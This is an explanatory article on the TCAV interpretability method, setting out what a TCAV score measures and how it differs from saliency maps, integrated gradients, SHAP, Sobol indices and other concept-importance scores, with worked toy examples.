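# Comparing TCAV scores with other attribution scores, and comparing concepts within one model

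## What does a TCAV score measure?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) is a method for finding out how a trained neural network's output responds to a concept that people can name. In the standard example, an analyst who wants to know whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" class collects pictures of striped things, runs the method and gets a number between 0 and 1. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV because the usual explanations of image classifiers assign importance to single pixels, which mean little to a person. The concept need not be one of the network's classes, and the network does not need retraining. Much of the later work on concept-based explanation builds on TCAV, according to *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025). That paper's own experiments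 extend to text and tables.

Analysts often run TCAV for several concepts and rank them by score. Whether the ranking is meaningful depends on what the score measures, which is narrower than "importance", the usual word for it.

### Layers, activations and class scores

A neural network computes its output in stages called layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, which are called the input's activations at that layer. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (Martin, 2019), a Cambridge master's dissertation on TCAV, uses the image classifier Inception v3, in which one late layer produces 131,072 activations for each picture. These activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point, so each picture becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

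The network ends by computing a class score, or logit, for each class and then converting these scores into probabilities.

The gradient of a class score at a layer is a list of rates, one for each activation. Each rate is how fast the class score changes as that activation grows while the others stay fixed. If the rate for an activation is 4, raising that activation by 0.01 raises the class score by about 0.04. The rates generally differ from one input to the next.

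### From example pictures to a direction

TCAV starts with two sets of images, one with examples of the concept and one with reference examples, which are often random images. The concept set can be small. Kim and colleagues used 30 images per concept from an image search engine in one of their tests. A few of the random images may happen to contain the concept, such as stripes, but Martin considers this harmless. Random images are also much easier to find than labelled ones. Wenkmann and Garreau note that a typical concept in Broden, a widely used collection of labelled concepts, has about 50 examples.

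The analyst picks a layer, runs the concept examples and the reference examples through the network, and records the layer's activations. The analyst then finds the direction that leads from the reference activations towards the concept activations. This direction is the concept activation vector (CAV), and there are two usual ways to fit it.

Kim and colleagues train a linear classifier, which separates the two groups of points with a flat boundary. The CAV is the vector perpendicular to that boundary, pointing to the side of the concept examples. In practice, it is the classifier's list of weights. The classifier may be a linear support vector machine, which is trained to leave a wide margin on both sides of the boundary, or a logistic regression, which models the probability that a point belongs to the concept group.

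Martin proposed a method that needs no classifier. Average the activations of the concept examples, average those of the reference examples, and subtract:

CAV = (mean activations of the concept examples) − (mean activations of the reference examples)

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) derive the same formula differently in *Navigating Neural Space*. Whereas a classifier predicts the label (striped or not) from the activations, they use regression to predict the activations from the label, and call the resulting vector a pattern-CAV. For yes/no labels, this vector is the difference between the two groups' mean activations.

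The classifier's weight vector and the difference of means can point in quite different directions. Suppose stripes raise one activation, while bright lighting raises both that activation and a second one. The classifier separates the groups better if it subtracts the second activation, because that cancels the effect of the lighting. The second activation therefore gets a negative weight, although stripes don't affect it. In the difference of means, its entry is zero, provided that both groups are equally well lit. Pahde and colleagues argue that this makes the difference of means the better choice for TCAV.

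Researchers commonly rescale the CAV to length 1, however they fit it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) explains that they work on the assumption that networks encode concepts as directions, under which the vector's length carries no meaning.

### From a direction to a score

Next the analyst takes inputs of the class in question, here pictures of zebras, and computes for each one the conceptual sensitivity S:

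S = (gradient of the class score at that input) · CAV

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. The result, S, is a rate of change. If the input's activations move a small step along the CAV, the change in the class score divided by the length of the step approaches S as the step shrinks. *Detecting Concepts*, Li's textbook chapter on the method, explains that S is positive when the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees, and negative when the angle is greater.

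Martin carried out the small step on 150 zebra pictures. He pushed their activations at a late layer towards "striped" by increasing amounts and recorded the probability of "zebra". With the smallest pushes, the probability rose for 146 of the 150 pictures, the same score as the gradient calculation gave. With large pushes, the probabilities climbed towards 1, a few of them after a brief dip.

That score is the last step, and it is only a count:

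TCAV score = (number of the class's inputs with S above zero) / (number of the class's inputs)

For Martin's zebras, the TCAV score is 146/150, or about 0.97. In *α-TCAV*, Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026) interpret scores near 1 as a mostly positive influence of the concept, scores near 0 as mostly negative, and scores near 0.5 as neutral.

The count discards the size of S, so a picture with a sensitivity of 0.001 adds as much to the score as one with a sensitivity of 50. Kim and colleagues noted that a different measure could take the magnitude into account.

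Published descriptions of the TCAV score also differ in which inputs they count and how they describe the model's output. Kim and colleagues count over all inputs of a class, whereas the general formula in Pahde and colleagues counts over inputs that contain the concept. For the output, Kim and colleagues differentiate the class score. The documentation of Xplique, a software library that implements TCAV, gives a formula with the class score but explains it as a rise in the class's probability. The class score and the probability can move in opposite directions. For example, a step towards stripes may raise the class score for "zebra" but lower its probability, if it raises the class score for "tiger" by more.

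Any two sets of pictures yield a CAV, even two random ones, so a single run is weak evidence. As part of the TCAV procedure, Kim and colleagues therefore refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with fresh reference examples each time, and keep a concept only if its scores stay consistent and differ significantly from 0.5. Li recommends at least ten sets of reference examples. In the original experiments, "dotted" failed this check, although it had scored high for zebras at one layer. Analysts usually report a concept's average score over the runs.

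### Two activations, two perfect scores

A layer small enough to work out by hand makes it plain how much the count leaves out. Let the layer have two activations, a1 and a2, and let the class score for "zebra" be

h = 4·a1 + 0.1·a2

Suppose striped pictures have average activations of (3, 2) and reference pictures have (1, 2). The difference is (2, 0), and scaling it to length 1 gives the CAV for stripes, (1, 0). Pictures of grass differ from the reference pictures only in a2, so the CAV for grass is (0, 1).

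Because h is a weighted sum, its gradient is (4, 0.1) for every input. The sensitivity to stripes is 4·1 + 0.1·0 = 4, and the sensitivity to grass is 4·0 + 0.1·1 = 0.1. Both are positive for every zebra picture, so both concepts get a TCAV score of 1.0, even though a step towards stripes raises the class score forty times as much as an equal step towards grass.

Using new reference examples does not reliably reveal the difference. It changes the CAVs slightly from run to run, and the weaker concept's score is more easily affected. If the CAV for grass tilts to (−0.03, 1), its sensitivity becomes −0.12 + 0.1 = −0.02, and its score drops from 1.0 to 0 for the whole class at once. The CAV for stripes could tilt much further before its score changed.

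Large networks contain layers that behave this way. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) applied TCAV to two standard image networks, ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, used to classify skin lesions. After the last layer tested, only an averaging step and a weighted sum remain, so the gradient is the same for every image and each run gives a score of exactly 0 or 1. With 20 runs per concept, as in this study, an average score of 0.8 at such a layer would mean that 16 of the 20 CAVs had a positive dot product with the gradient. Most readers would wrongly take it to mean that 80% of the images responded to the concept.

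### Encoding, sensitivity and contribution

TCAV addresses whether the network's score for "zebra" responds to stripes. Whether the network encodes stripes, and how much of a particular picture's score is due to its stripes, are separate questions. People can easily draw conclusions about those too from a result like the 1.0 for stripes, partly because researchers use terms loosely. Schnoor and colleagues, for instance, introduce the sensitivity S as a way to quantify a concept's "contribution".

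A layer encodes a concept if one can tell from its activations whether the concept is present. The natural measure of this is the accuracy of the CAV's classifier on held-out pictures, and Schnoor and colleagues use it this way. Kim and colleagues found that this accuracy was high throughout the network for colours, and rose towards the later layers for objects and other more abstract concepts. Martin found much the same in Inception v3, except that accuracy for colours rarely passed 90%, possibly because random reference pictures often also contain the colour.

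High classifier accuracy does not mean that the output depends on the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, points out that activations can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later computation uses. If the toy layer had a third activation that was high whenever a picture had a watermark, and h stayed the same, a classifier would detect the watermark without error, but the sensitivity of the class score to it would be zero. Elazar and colleagues (2021; summarised in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, 2026) tested trained models by removing a property from a model's internal representation and measuring what happened to the model's behaviour. They found that how well a classifier could detect the property beforehand did not correlate with the property's importance to the task.

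Martin fitted a CAV for "banded", a texture of broad regular bands, and sorted zebra pictures by their similarity to it. The sorting worked remarkably well, so the CAV had evidently picked up something real, but its TCAV score for "zebra" was 0. This means that S was not above zero for any of the pictures. Because S sums over so many activations, it is unlikely to be exactly zero, so a small step towards "banded" probably lowered the output for every zebra picture. Martin took the score to mean that banding has minimal predictive value for zebras, but it more likely reflects a consistent negative response.

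A feature's contribution is the part of the output that is due to the feature being present, compared with a baseline that represents its absence. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, distinguish contribution from sensitivity with an example. A model predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, as 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The prediction is almost ten times as sensitive to the second investment, so the next dollar should go there. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, then with a baseline of zero, the first contributes $105,000 to the predicted capital and the second $10,000. Sensitivity and contribution therefore rank the two investments in opposite orders, and both rankings are correct.

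*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), which deals with language models, makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls the rate of change "sensitivity" and the effect of an input on the prediction "saliency". The second term is unfortunate because the classic saliency map of an image plots rates of change.

S does not measure how much of the concept an input contains. In the toy layer, the sensitivity to grass is 0.1 whether the zebra is on a lawn or on bare sand. A concept's contribution, however, does depend on the picture. With zero activations as the baseline, stripes contribute 4·a1 to the class score and grass contributes 0.1·a2, so grass contributes more when a2 is over forty times as large as a1. Both concepts have a TCAV score of 1.0 regardless of which contributes more.

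## How does a TCAV score differ from a saliency map or integrated gradients?

Pixel-based explanations, which TCAV was designed to improve on, also differ in whether they measure sensitivity or contribution. A saliency map shows how sensitive the class score is to each pixel, while integrated gradients estimates how much each pixel contributes to the score. All three methods use gradients of the class score, so their formulas are easy to compare.

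### The formulas side by side

Let h be the class score and xᵢ the value of one pixel in the picture x (or of one of the pixel's three colour channels, if the picture is in colour). The gradient entry ∂h/∂xᵢ is the rate at which h changes with that pixel value, rather than with an activation.

- Saliency: |∂h/∂xᵢ|
- Gradient times input: xᵢ · ∂h/∂xᵢ
- Integrated gradients: (xᵢ − bᵢ) · (average of ∂h/∂xᵢ along the straight line from b to x)
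- Conceptual sensitivity: S = v1 · ∂h/∂a1 + v2 · ∂h/∂a2 + …

Here b is a baseline picture, a1, a2 and so on are the activations of a hidden layer (one between the input and the output), and v1, v2 and so on are the entries of the CAV.

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman proposed the saliency map in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013). They reasoned from a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any one picture, and the gradient gives that function's weights. For colour pictures, they keep the largest absolute gradient value among each pixel's three channels. A bright spot on the map marks a pixel where a small change would move the class score a lot, up or down. Ancona and colleagues point out that the map cannot separate evidence for the class from evidence against it,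 because the absolute value removes the sign.

Gradient times input keeps the sign and multiplies the gradient by the pixel's value. The result estimates how much the class score would drop if the pixel were set to zero, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) explain in *Not Just A Black Box*. The estimate is exact only if the gradient stays constant as the pixel goes from its present value to zero.

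Integrated gradients drops that assumption. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, choose a baseline that carries no signal, usually a black picture, and fade from it to the real picture in a straight line. They compute the gradient at many points on the way and average. In exact form the average is an integral,

∫₀¹ ∂h/∂xᵢ (b + α(x − b)) dα

where α = 0 is the baseline and α = 1 the picture. In practice 20 to 300 points usually bring the result within 5% of the exact value.

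Conceptual sensitivity uses the same kind of derivative as saliency. If the chosen layer were the pixels themselves, and the CAV had a 1 for one pixel and a 0 for all the others, S would be ∂h/∂xᵢ, the saliency value with its sign kept. TCAV takes the derivative at a hidden layer instead, along a direction that mixes many activations. It then keeps only the sign and counts the inputs in a class for which the sign is positive.

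S is also closely related to gradient times input. Applied to a hidden layer and summed over all activations, that method gives a1 · ∂h/∂a1 + a2 · ∂h/∂a2 + …, which is the formula for S with the picture's own activations in place of the CAV. Because the CAV is the same for every picture, how much of the concept a picture contains can affect S only by changing the gradient.

### One picture, two rankings

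In the toy layer with h = 4·a1 + 0.1·a2, stripes raise a1 and grass raises a2. A picture of a distant zebra on a large lawn has activations a = (0.5, 30), so its class score is 4·0.5 + 0.1·30 = 5.

| | Stripes | Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual sensitivity | 4 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times activation | 2 | 3 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline (0, 0) | 2 | 3 |
| TCAV score for the class | 1.0 | 1.0 |

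Stripes rank first by sensitivity and grass ranks first by contribution, but the two have the same TCAV score. The two contribution methods agree because the gradient of a weighted sum is constant, so averaging it along a path gives the same gradient.

One weakness of contributions is that they depend on the baseline. The reference pictures had average activations of (1, 2). With that average as the baseline, stripes contribute 4·(0.5 − 1) = −2 and grass contributes 0.1·(30 − 2) = 2.8. Stripes now count against "zebra" instead of supporting it, because this picture has less stripes activation than the average reference picture. Both values are correct, but 2 is measured against no stripes activation and −2 against the average amount, so anyone who reports a contribution has to state the baseline.

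Unlike integrated gradients, TCAV does not require choosing a baseline. Its reference examples only help set the direction of the CAV, and the derivative is taken at the picture's own activations.

### Adding up to the output

With the zero baseline, the contributions above add up to 5, which is the class score (5) minus the score at the baseline (0). With the other baseline, they add up to 0.8, which is 5 − 4.2. Integrated gradients contributions always add up to this difference in class score if the network's output is smooth almost everywhere, a property called completeness. It holds because the rates of change along the path from baseline to picture add up to the total change, just as a car's speed added up over a journey gives the distance travelled.

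*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness gives an attribution's size and sign a definite meaning. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions* (2022) explains that each attribution can then be read as a portion of the change in output. Sundararajan and colleagues applied this to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. For one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

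TCAV scores can't be read as shares of the output. The scores for stripes and grass add up to 2.0, and testing a third concept could raise the total to 3.0 without any change in the network. A score of 0.9 also doesn't mean that the concept accounts for 90% of anything in the output.

SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also satisfies completeness, but it divides the output differently. It starts from the model's average output, adds the input's features one at a time, and records how much the expected output changes with each. The change can depend on which features have already been added, so a feature's SHAP value is the average change over all possible orders. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP value is the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average. In the toy layer,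 SHAP would also give −2 and 2.8 if the averages came from the reference pictures.

The two methods give different attributions for other functions. In an example from Sundararajan and colleagues, a function returns the smaller of two numbers, so its output rises from 0 to 1 between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole rise to the first number because it is the smaller one all along the path. Averaging over orders assigns ½ to each because changing either number alone leaves the output at 0. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

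So completeness is a useful check on the total of the attributions, but it doesn't determine how that total is divided among the features. In the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) are sceptical of treating such properties as necessary, since different lists of reasonable-looking requirements single out different methods. Ancona and colleagues compared gradient times input, integrated gradients and several similar methods, and proved a related limit. The model must behave linearly for the attributions of every group of features to add up to the drop in output from removing that group. Otherwise features interact, and one number per feature can't record the interactions.

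### Saturation

In the toy layer, sensitivity and contribution differ only because pictures contain different amounts of stripes and grass. In a network with bends in it, the sensitivity can vanish while the contribution is large. The standard example comes from Sundararajan and colleagues:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. As x goes from 0 to 1, f rises steadily from 0 to 1, then stays at 1 for larger x.

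At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0. Saliency is therefore 0, and gradient times input is 2·0 = 0. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 averages the gradient along the path from 0 to 2. The gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is (2 − 0)·0.5 = 1. This equals f(2) − f(0), as completeness requires.

The function has saturated, so increasing x slightly makes no difference, although removing x would lower the output from 1 to 0. For TCAV, suppose x is the activation that represents stripes and the CAV points along it. If x is above 1 in every zebra picture, S is 0 for all of them. TCAV counts only pictures with S above 0, so the TCAV score is 0 even though the whole class score depends on stripes. A concept that lowers the class score in every picture would also get a TCAV score of 0.

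As with Martin's "banded" CAV, an exact zero is unlikely in a real network. Small leftover effects then determine the sign of the sensitivity, which may be worse than a zero. If we add a slight slope to the function, so that f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) + 0.01·x, the sensitivity at x = 2 is 0.01, and the TCAV score for a class of such pictures is 1.0. With −0.01·x instead, the sensitivity is −0.01 and the TCAV score is 0, but the contribution hardly changes, from 1.02 to 0.98.

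Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, raise this problem for conceptual sensitivity itself, before TCAV takes its sign. A large S shows that the gradient aligns well with the CAV, but not how much the concept contributed to the decision. A push towards the concept might raise the prediction from 0.1 to 0.9, or only from 0.9 to 0.92. Some of this comes from the last step of the network, since a probability close to 1 has little room to rise. Using the class score, as Kim and colleagues do, avoids that part of the problem but not saturation inside the network.

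Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to recognise DNA sequences that contain two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. In a sequence with both, gradient times input missed GATA altogether. Their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each activation with its value at a baseline, found both patterns. Saturation can cause this sort of omission, though other features of the network could have caused it here.

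A low TCAV score is therefore poor evidence that a network could do without a concept. It is better evidence that, for most of the pictures tested, adding slightly more of the concept would not raise the class score.

### What each method scores

Like TCAV, Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works at a hidden layer. In an image network, such a layer usually consists of feature maps, small grids that show how strongly a learned pattern appears at each position. Grad-CAM averages the class score's gradient over each map to get that map's weight. It then takes the weighted sum of the maps and sets negative values to zero, which gives a coarse heat map for one picture and one class.

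| Method | What gets a score | One input or a class? | Signed? | Needs a baseline? | Complete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Each pixel | One input | No | No | No |
| Gradient times input | Each pixel or activation | One input | Yes | Zero, by implication | Only in special cases, such as linear models |
| Integrated gradients | Each pixel or activation | One input | Yes | Yes | Yes |
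| Grad-CAM | Each position in a layer's grid | One input | No | No | No |
| SHAP | Each feature, such as a word or a patch of pixels | One input | Yes | Yes, the average output | Yes |
| Conceptual sensitivity | A concept | One input | Yes | No | No |
| TCAV score | A concept | A class | Only as above or below 0.5 | No | No |

The words "local" and "global" are confusing here because researchers use them in two ways. Kim and colleagues call an explanation local if it holds for one input and global if it holds for a whole class. Ancona and colleagues call a method local if it describes tiny changes around an input and global if it measures a feature's effect against a baseline. Integrated gradients is therefore local and TCAV global under the first definition, but integrated gradients is global and TCAV local under the second.

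Analysts also choose the baseline for integrated gradients, which the table doesn't show, and a poor choice can hide important pixels. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a black camera. With a black baseline, xᵢ − bᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so the camera's body gets no attribution, however much the network relies on it.

### Why pixel maps do not average into a concept score

TCAV combines results from many individual images into one score for a class. Schrouff and colleagues note that a pixel's importance is specific to one image and can't simply be averaged to learn what matters for a class. Averaging saliency maps over a few hundred zebra pictures is therefore not a reliable way to test whether stripes matter to the zebra class.

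Pixel attributions are hard to combine across pictures, mainly because a pixel has no fixed meaning. The pixel in row 100 and column 80 may show a stripe in one picture, sky in the next and a zebra's ear in a third. Averaging the attributions over all the pictures mostly shows where zebras tend to appear in the frame. TCAV can count across pictures because a CAV represents the same direction in each one.

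Differences in sign make it even harder to average saliency maps across pictures. Suppose a pixel falls on a white stripe in one picture, where brightening it raises the class score at a rate of 0.2, and on a black stripe in another, where brightening it weakens the contrast and changes the score at a rate of −0.2. The signed average is 0, as if the pixel didn't matter in either picture. The average of the absolute values is 0.2, the same as for a pixel that raises the score at that rate in both pictures when brightened.

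Aligning the pictures would help match positions across them, but the attributions would still be for pixels rather than concepts. The same pixels on a zebra's flank carry its stripes, its colours and part of its outline. *Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a golf ball, where a map that highlights the ball does not show whether the network recognised it by its round shape or its dimples. Someone could outline the relevant region in each picture by hand and add up the attributions inside it, but the total would include attributions for everything in that region. Some concepts, such as dim lighting, have no region to outline.

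Kim and colleagues note that if the ears are brighter in one cat's saliency map than in another's, that doesn't show how much ears matter for "cat" in general. The reader has to inspect picture after picture to form an impression, and can't direct the maps towards ears.

### Why a TCAV score has no location

Unlike TCAV scores, pixel maps show where in a picture the network is sensitive. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 competition. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winning entry, which is respectable given that their network had learned only from labels for whole pictures. Integrated gradients can show finer detail. In a network that grades eye disease from retinal scans, Sundararajan and colleagues found positive attributions around the edges of lesions and negative ones inside them. However, Kim and colleagues cite work by Adebayo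 and colleagues (2018) in which networks with random weights produced saliency maps similar to those of the trained network, so a map that looks sensible may reflect the picture more than what the network learned.

TCAV discards location information when it computes S. Kim and colleagues flatten the layer's feature maps into one long list before they fit the CAV. In the Inception v3 layer mentioned earlier, for example, the 131,072 activations come from 2,048 feature maps with 64 positions each. The dot product then adds the products from all positions into a single number, so a large effect in the top left corner can't be distinguished from an equal effect at the bottom.

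A map of the 64 separate partial sums would be misleading. It would show where a step towards stripes would change the class score, even if there are no stripes there.

To find the concept itself, one has to use the activations without the gradient. De Santis and colleagues do this by averaging the CAV over positions to get one weight per feature map, summing the image's feature maps with these weights, and keeping the positive values. The resulting "concept map" shows where the layer's activations resemble the concept, regardless of class. It also provides a check that a TCAV score alone does not. If the map for "striped" highlights the savannah behind the zebra, the CAV probably represents something other than stripes, and a high score for it would be easy to misread.

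## How does it differ from other scores of concept importance?

Several later methods estimate a concept's contribution, much as integrated gradients estimates a pixel's. To do this, they must measure how much of the concept a particular picture's activations contain, which TCAV does not need to do.

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, give the most general way to get this number. They write a picture's activations a as a weighted sum of concept vectors:

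a ≈ u1·c1 + u2·c2 + …

Here c1 is the vector for the first concept, c2 the vector for the second, and so on. The coefficient u1 is the amount of the first concept in the picture. If the rest of the network runs on this sum instead of on a, the class score h becomes a function of the coefficients. An analyst can then apply any attribution method designed for pixels to the coefficients and read the result as a score for each concept.

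### Where the coefficients come from

Fel and colleagues show that the main methods for finding concepts automatically all produce a sum of this kind, under different constraints. ACE clusters the activations and assigns each input to one cluster, so an input can contain only one concept. Principal component analysis finds perpendicular directions in which the activations vary most, so it may miss something that every picture of the class shares, such as the dog's head in pictures of dogs. ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which allows no negative numbers in the coefficients or the vectors, so a picture is a sum of parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild the activations from a few active features at a time. None of these methods names the concepts it finds, so the analyst has to look at the pictures with the largest coefficients and decide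 what they have in common. In TCAV, the analyst picks the concept first.

The sum only approximates the activations, sometimes roughly. On the last hidden layer of ResNet-50, Fel and colleagues report a relative error of 0.54 for principal component analysis and 0.57 for NMF, where 0 is a perfect reconstruction. Any importance score computed this way measures the network's response to the rebuilt activations, which may differ from its response to the picture.

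A coefficient also depends on which other concepts are in the sum. An analyst can fit a CAV for stripes without deciding what else to test, but in the framework, adding a vector for "savannah" can change the amount of stripes assigned to a picture even when the picture and the network stay the same.

### From the coefficients to a score

If u1 grows by a small amount, the activations move by that amount times c1. By the chain rule,

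∂h/∂u1 = (gradient of h) · c1

which is the conceptual sensitivity S, with c1 as the CAV. The quantity behind TCAV is therefore the framework's version of a saliency map with the sign kept. The other pixel methods have counterparts too:

- Gradient times input: u1 · ∂h/∂u1
- Integrated gradients: u1 · (average of ∂h/∂u1 while all the coefficients grow together from 0 to their actual values)
- Occlusion: h with all the coefficients, minus h with u1 set to 0
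- Total Sobol index: (variance of h when only u1 varies, averaged over settings of the other coefficients) / (variance of h when all of them vary)

Unlike S, the first three of these don't depend on the length of the concept vector. Doubling c1 doubles S but halves the coefficient needed to rebuild the same activations, so the product of the two stays the same.

The Sobol index comes from sensitivity analysis, the study of how uncertainty in a model's inputs affects its output. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) applied it to concepts in *CRAFT* because they distrusted TCAV's gradients, which are noisy in neural networks and get noisier the farther the chosen layer is from the output. CRAFT multiplies each concept's coefficient by its own random number between 0 and 1, runs the rest of the network, and repeats this many times. A concept's total Sobol index includes its own effect on the class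 score and its interactions with all the other concepts. *FACE* (2025), a newer method for extracting concepts from image classifiers, also ranks concepts by their total Sobol indices instead of by TCAV.

A Sobol index has no sign. A concept that lowers the class score by 3 gets the same index as one that raises it by 3, because both change the output by the same amount.

In the toy layer, the picture of a distant zebra on a large lawn had activations (0.5, 30) and a class score of 5, of which stripes contributed 2 and grass 3. With random multipliers m1 and m2, the class score is 2·m1 + 3·m2. The two terms have variances in the ratio 4 to 9, so the indices are 4/13 for stripes and 9/13 for grass.

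That class score is easy for the contribution methods to handle because it is a weighted sum. A harder case is a network that can recognise a zebra by its stripes alone or its mane alone. Let h be the smaller of u1 + u2 and 1, and let the picture have u1 = u2 = 1.

| | Distant zebra: stripes, grass | Stripes or mane: each concept |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient (S) | 4, 0.1 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2, 3 | 0 |
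| Occlusion | 2, 3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 2, 3 | 0.5 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.31, 0.69 | 0.6 |

In the second case, either concept alone is enough to bring h to 1, so slightly changing or removing just one of them makes no difference. Integrated gradients removes both together and splits the change in h between them. The Sobol indices add up to 1.2 because the interaction counts towards both concepts. An occlusion score of 0 correctly shows that removing only stripes would not change h, but it does not mean that stripes play no part.

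### Deleting and inserting concepts

Researchers need some way to choose between these scores. Fel and colleagues adapt three tests that others had developed for pixel maps.

In concept deletion, the analyst ranks a picture's concepts by score and sets their coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring concept. If the ranking is good, the class score should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the class-score curve is better. Concept insertion starts with all coefficients at zero and restores them one at a time in the same order, so a larger area is better. The third test, C-μFidelity, removes random groups of concepts and measures the correlation between the drop in the class score and the sum of the removed concepts' scores.

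For the distant zebra, ranking concepts by contribution does better than ranking them by sensitivity in both the deletion and insertion tests. Ranking by contribution deletes grass first, and the class score falls from 5 to 2 to 0, while ranking by sensitivity deletes stripes first, and the score falls from 5 to 3 to 0. In the insertion test, the score rises from 0 to 3 to 5 with the contribution ranking and from 0 to 2 to 5 with the sensitivity ranking.

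Fel and colleagues ran the tests at several depths of a ResNet-50 with eight scoring methods. On average, all three tests gave better results towards the end of the network. At the penultimate layer, they could go further and prove which methods are best. There the class score is a weighted sum of the activations, h = W·a + b, where W is a list of fixed weights and b a constant. Substituting the concept vectors gives

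h = u1·(W·c1) + u2·(W·c2) + … + b

so every concept has a term of its own, and removing the concept removes exactly that term.

By the theorem, any method that ranks concepts in the order of these terms gives the best possible deletion and insertion curves. The published proof uses matroid theory, a branch of combinatorics, but the idea is simple. After n insertions, the class score is b plus the terms of the n inserted concepts, so it is highest when those are the n largest terms. Inserting concepts from the largest term to the smallest achieves this for every n, and the same order is best for deletion.

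Gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion all satisfy the condition, because each equals the term. (The paper's appendix gives half the term for integrated gradients, apparently by mistake, but this does not affect the ranking.) RISE also satisfies it, because it averages the class score over random settings in which one concept stays whole, and at this layer that average is a constant plus half the term. The same four methods also reach a correlation of 1 on C-μFidelity, by a second theorem.

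The plain gradient has no such guarantee. At the penultimate layer it equals W·c1, which is the term without its coefficient, so it ranks the concepts identically for every picture, including pictures that contain none of the top concept. It gives the best order if all the coefficients are equal, but they may not be. At this layer, the TCAV score ties all concepts with a positive W·c1 at 1.0.

Sobol indices aren't among the optimal methods either. At this layer they are proportional to the square of each concept's term, so they give the best order when every term is positive but can rank a concept with a strongly negative term first.

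The theorems establish optimality only when the class score is a weighted sum, and they fail at earlier layers, as the zebra with stripes and a mane showed. They are also close to circular, because the tests remove a concept by setting its coefficient to zero and the winning methods measure the effect of doing that. The theorems don't address whether zero is a sensible baseline or whether any real picture would produce the activations that remain.

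Even so, they have been influential. *Decompose the Model* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2024) chose integrated gradients partly because of its results on these tests, and extended it to measure how much a concept in one layer contributes to a concept in a later one. *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) used the concept version of integrated gradients to find out whether the concepts two networks share matter more to their decisions than the concepts only one of them has.

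### Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity

An analyst who has already chosen a concept may not want to extract a whole set of others. Integrated Conceptual Sensitivity (ICS), from Schrouff and colleagues, works with a single CAV of length 1:

ICS = [(a − a′) · CAV] × [average of S along the straight line from a′ to a]

Here a′ is the baseline. The first factor measures how much further the picture lies along the CAV than the baseline does, so it serves as the coefficient. The second factor is TCAV's own derivative, averaged along a path so that saturation at the picture itself doesn't mask the concept's effect. For a class, Schrouff and colleagues take the mean ICS over many pictures. In their test of a basketball class, the TCAV scores for "ball", "hoop", "floor" and "jersey" were all 1, while the mean ICS ranked the ball first and the hoop second.

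The formula becomes much simpler with what they call a concept-forgetting baseline. Start from the picture's activations and step back along the CAV by a distance λ:

a′ = a − λ·CAV

The difference a − a′ is then λ·CAV, and because the CAV has length 1, the first factor is λ. The path from a′ to a runs exactly along the CAV, so S is the slope of h on this path. Multiplying the length of a path by the average slope gives the total rise, and therefore

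ICS = h(a) − h(a′)

This is the change in output when the concept is removed, and computing it takes two runs of the later layers and no gradients. For the distant zebra, λ = 0.5 takes the activations from (0.5, 30) to (0, 30) and the class score from 5 to 3, so the ICS of stripes is 2. (Schrouff and colleagues use the predicted probability as h, but the derivation is the same for the class score.)

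The analyst has to choose λ. A very small λ gives every concept a score near zero, while a very large one can change the prediction so much that every direction looks relevant. One option is to choose λ separately for each picture so that a′ lands on the boundary of the CAV's classifier, where the classifier's output counts neither for nor against the concept.

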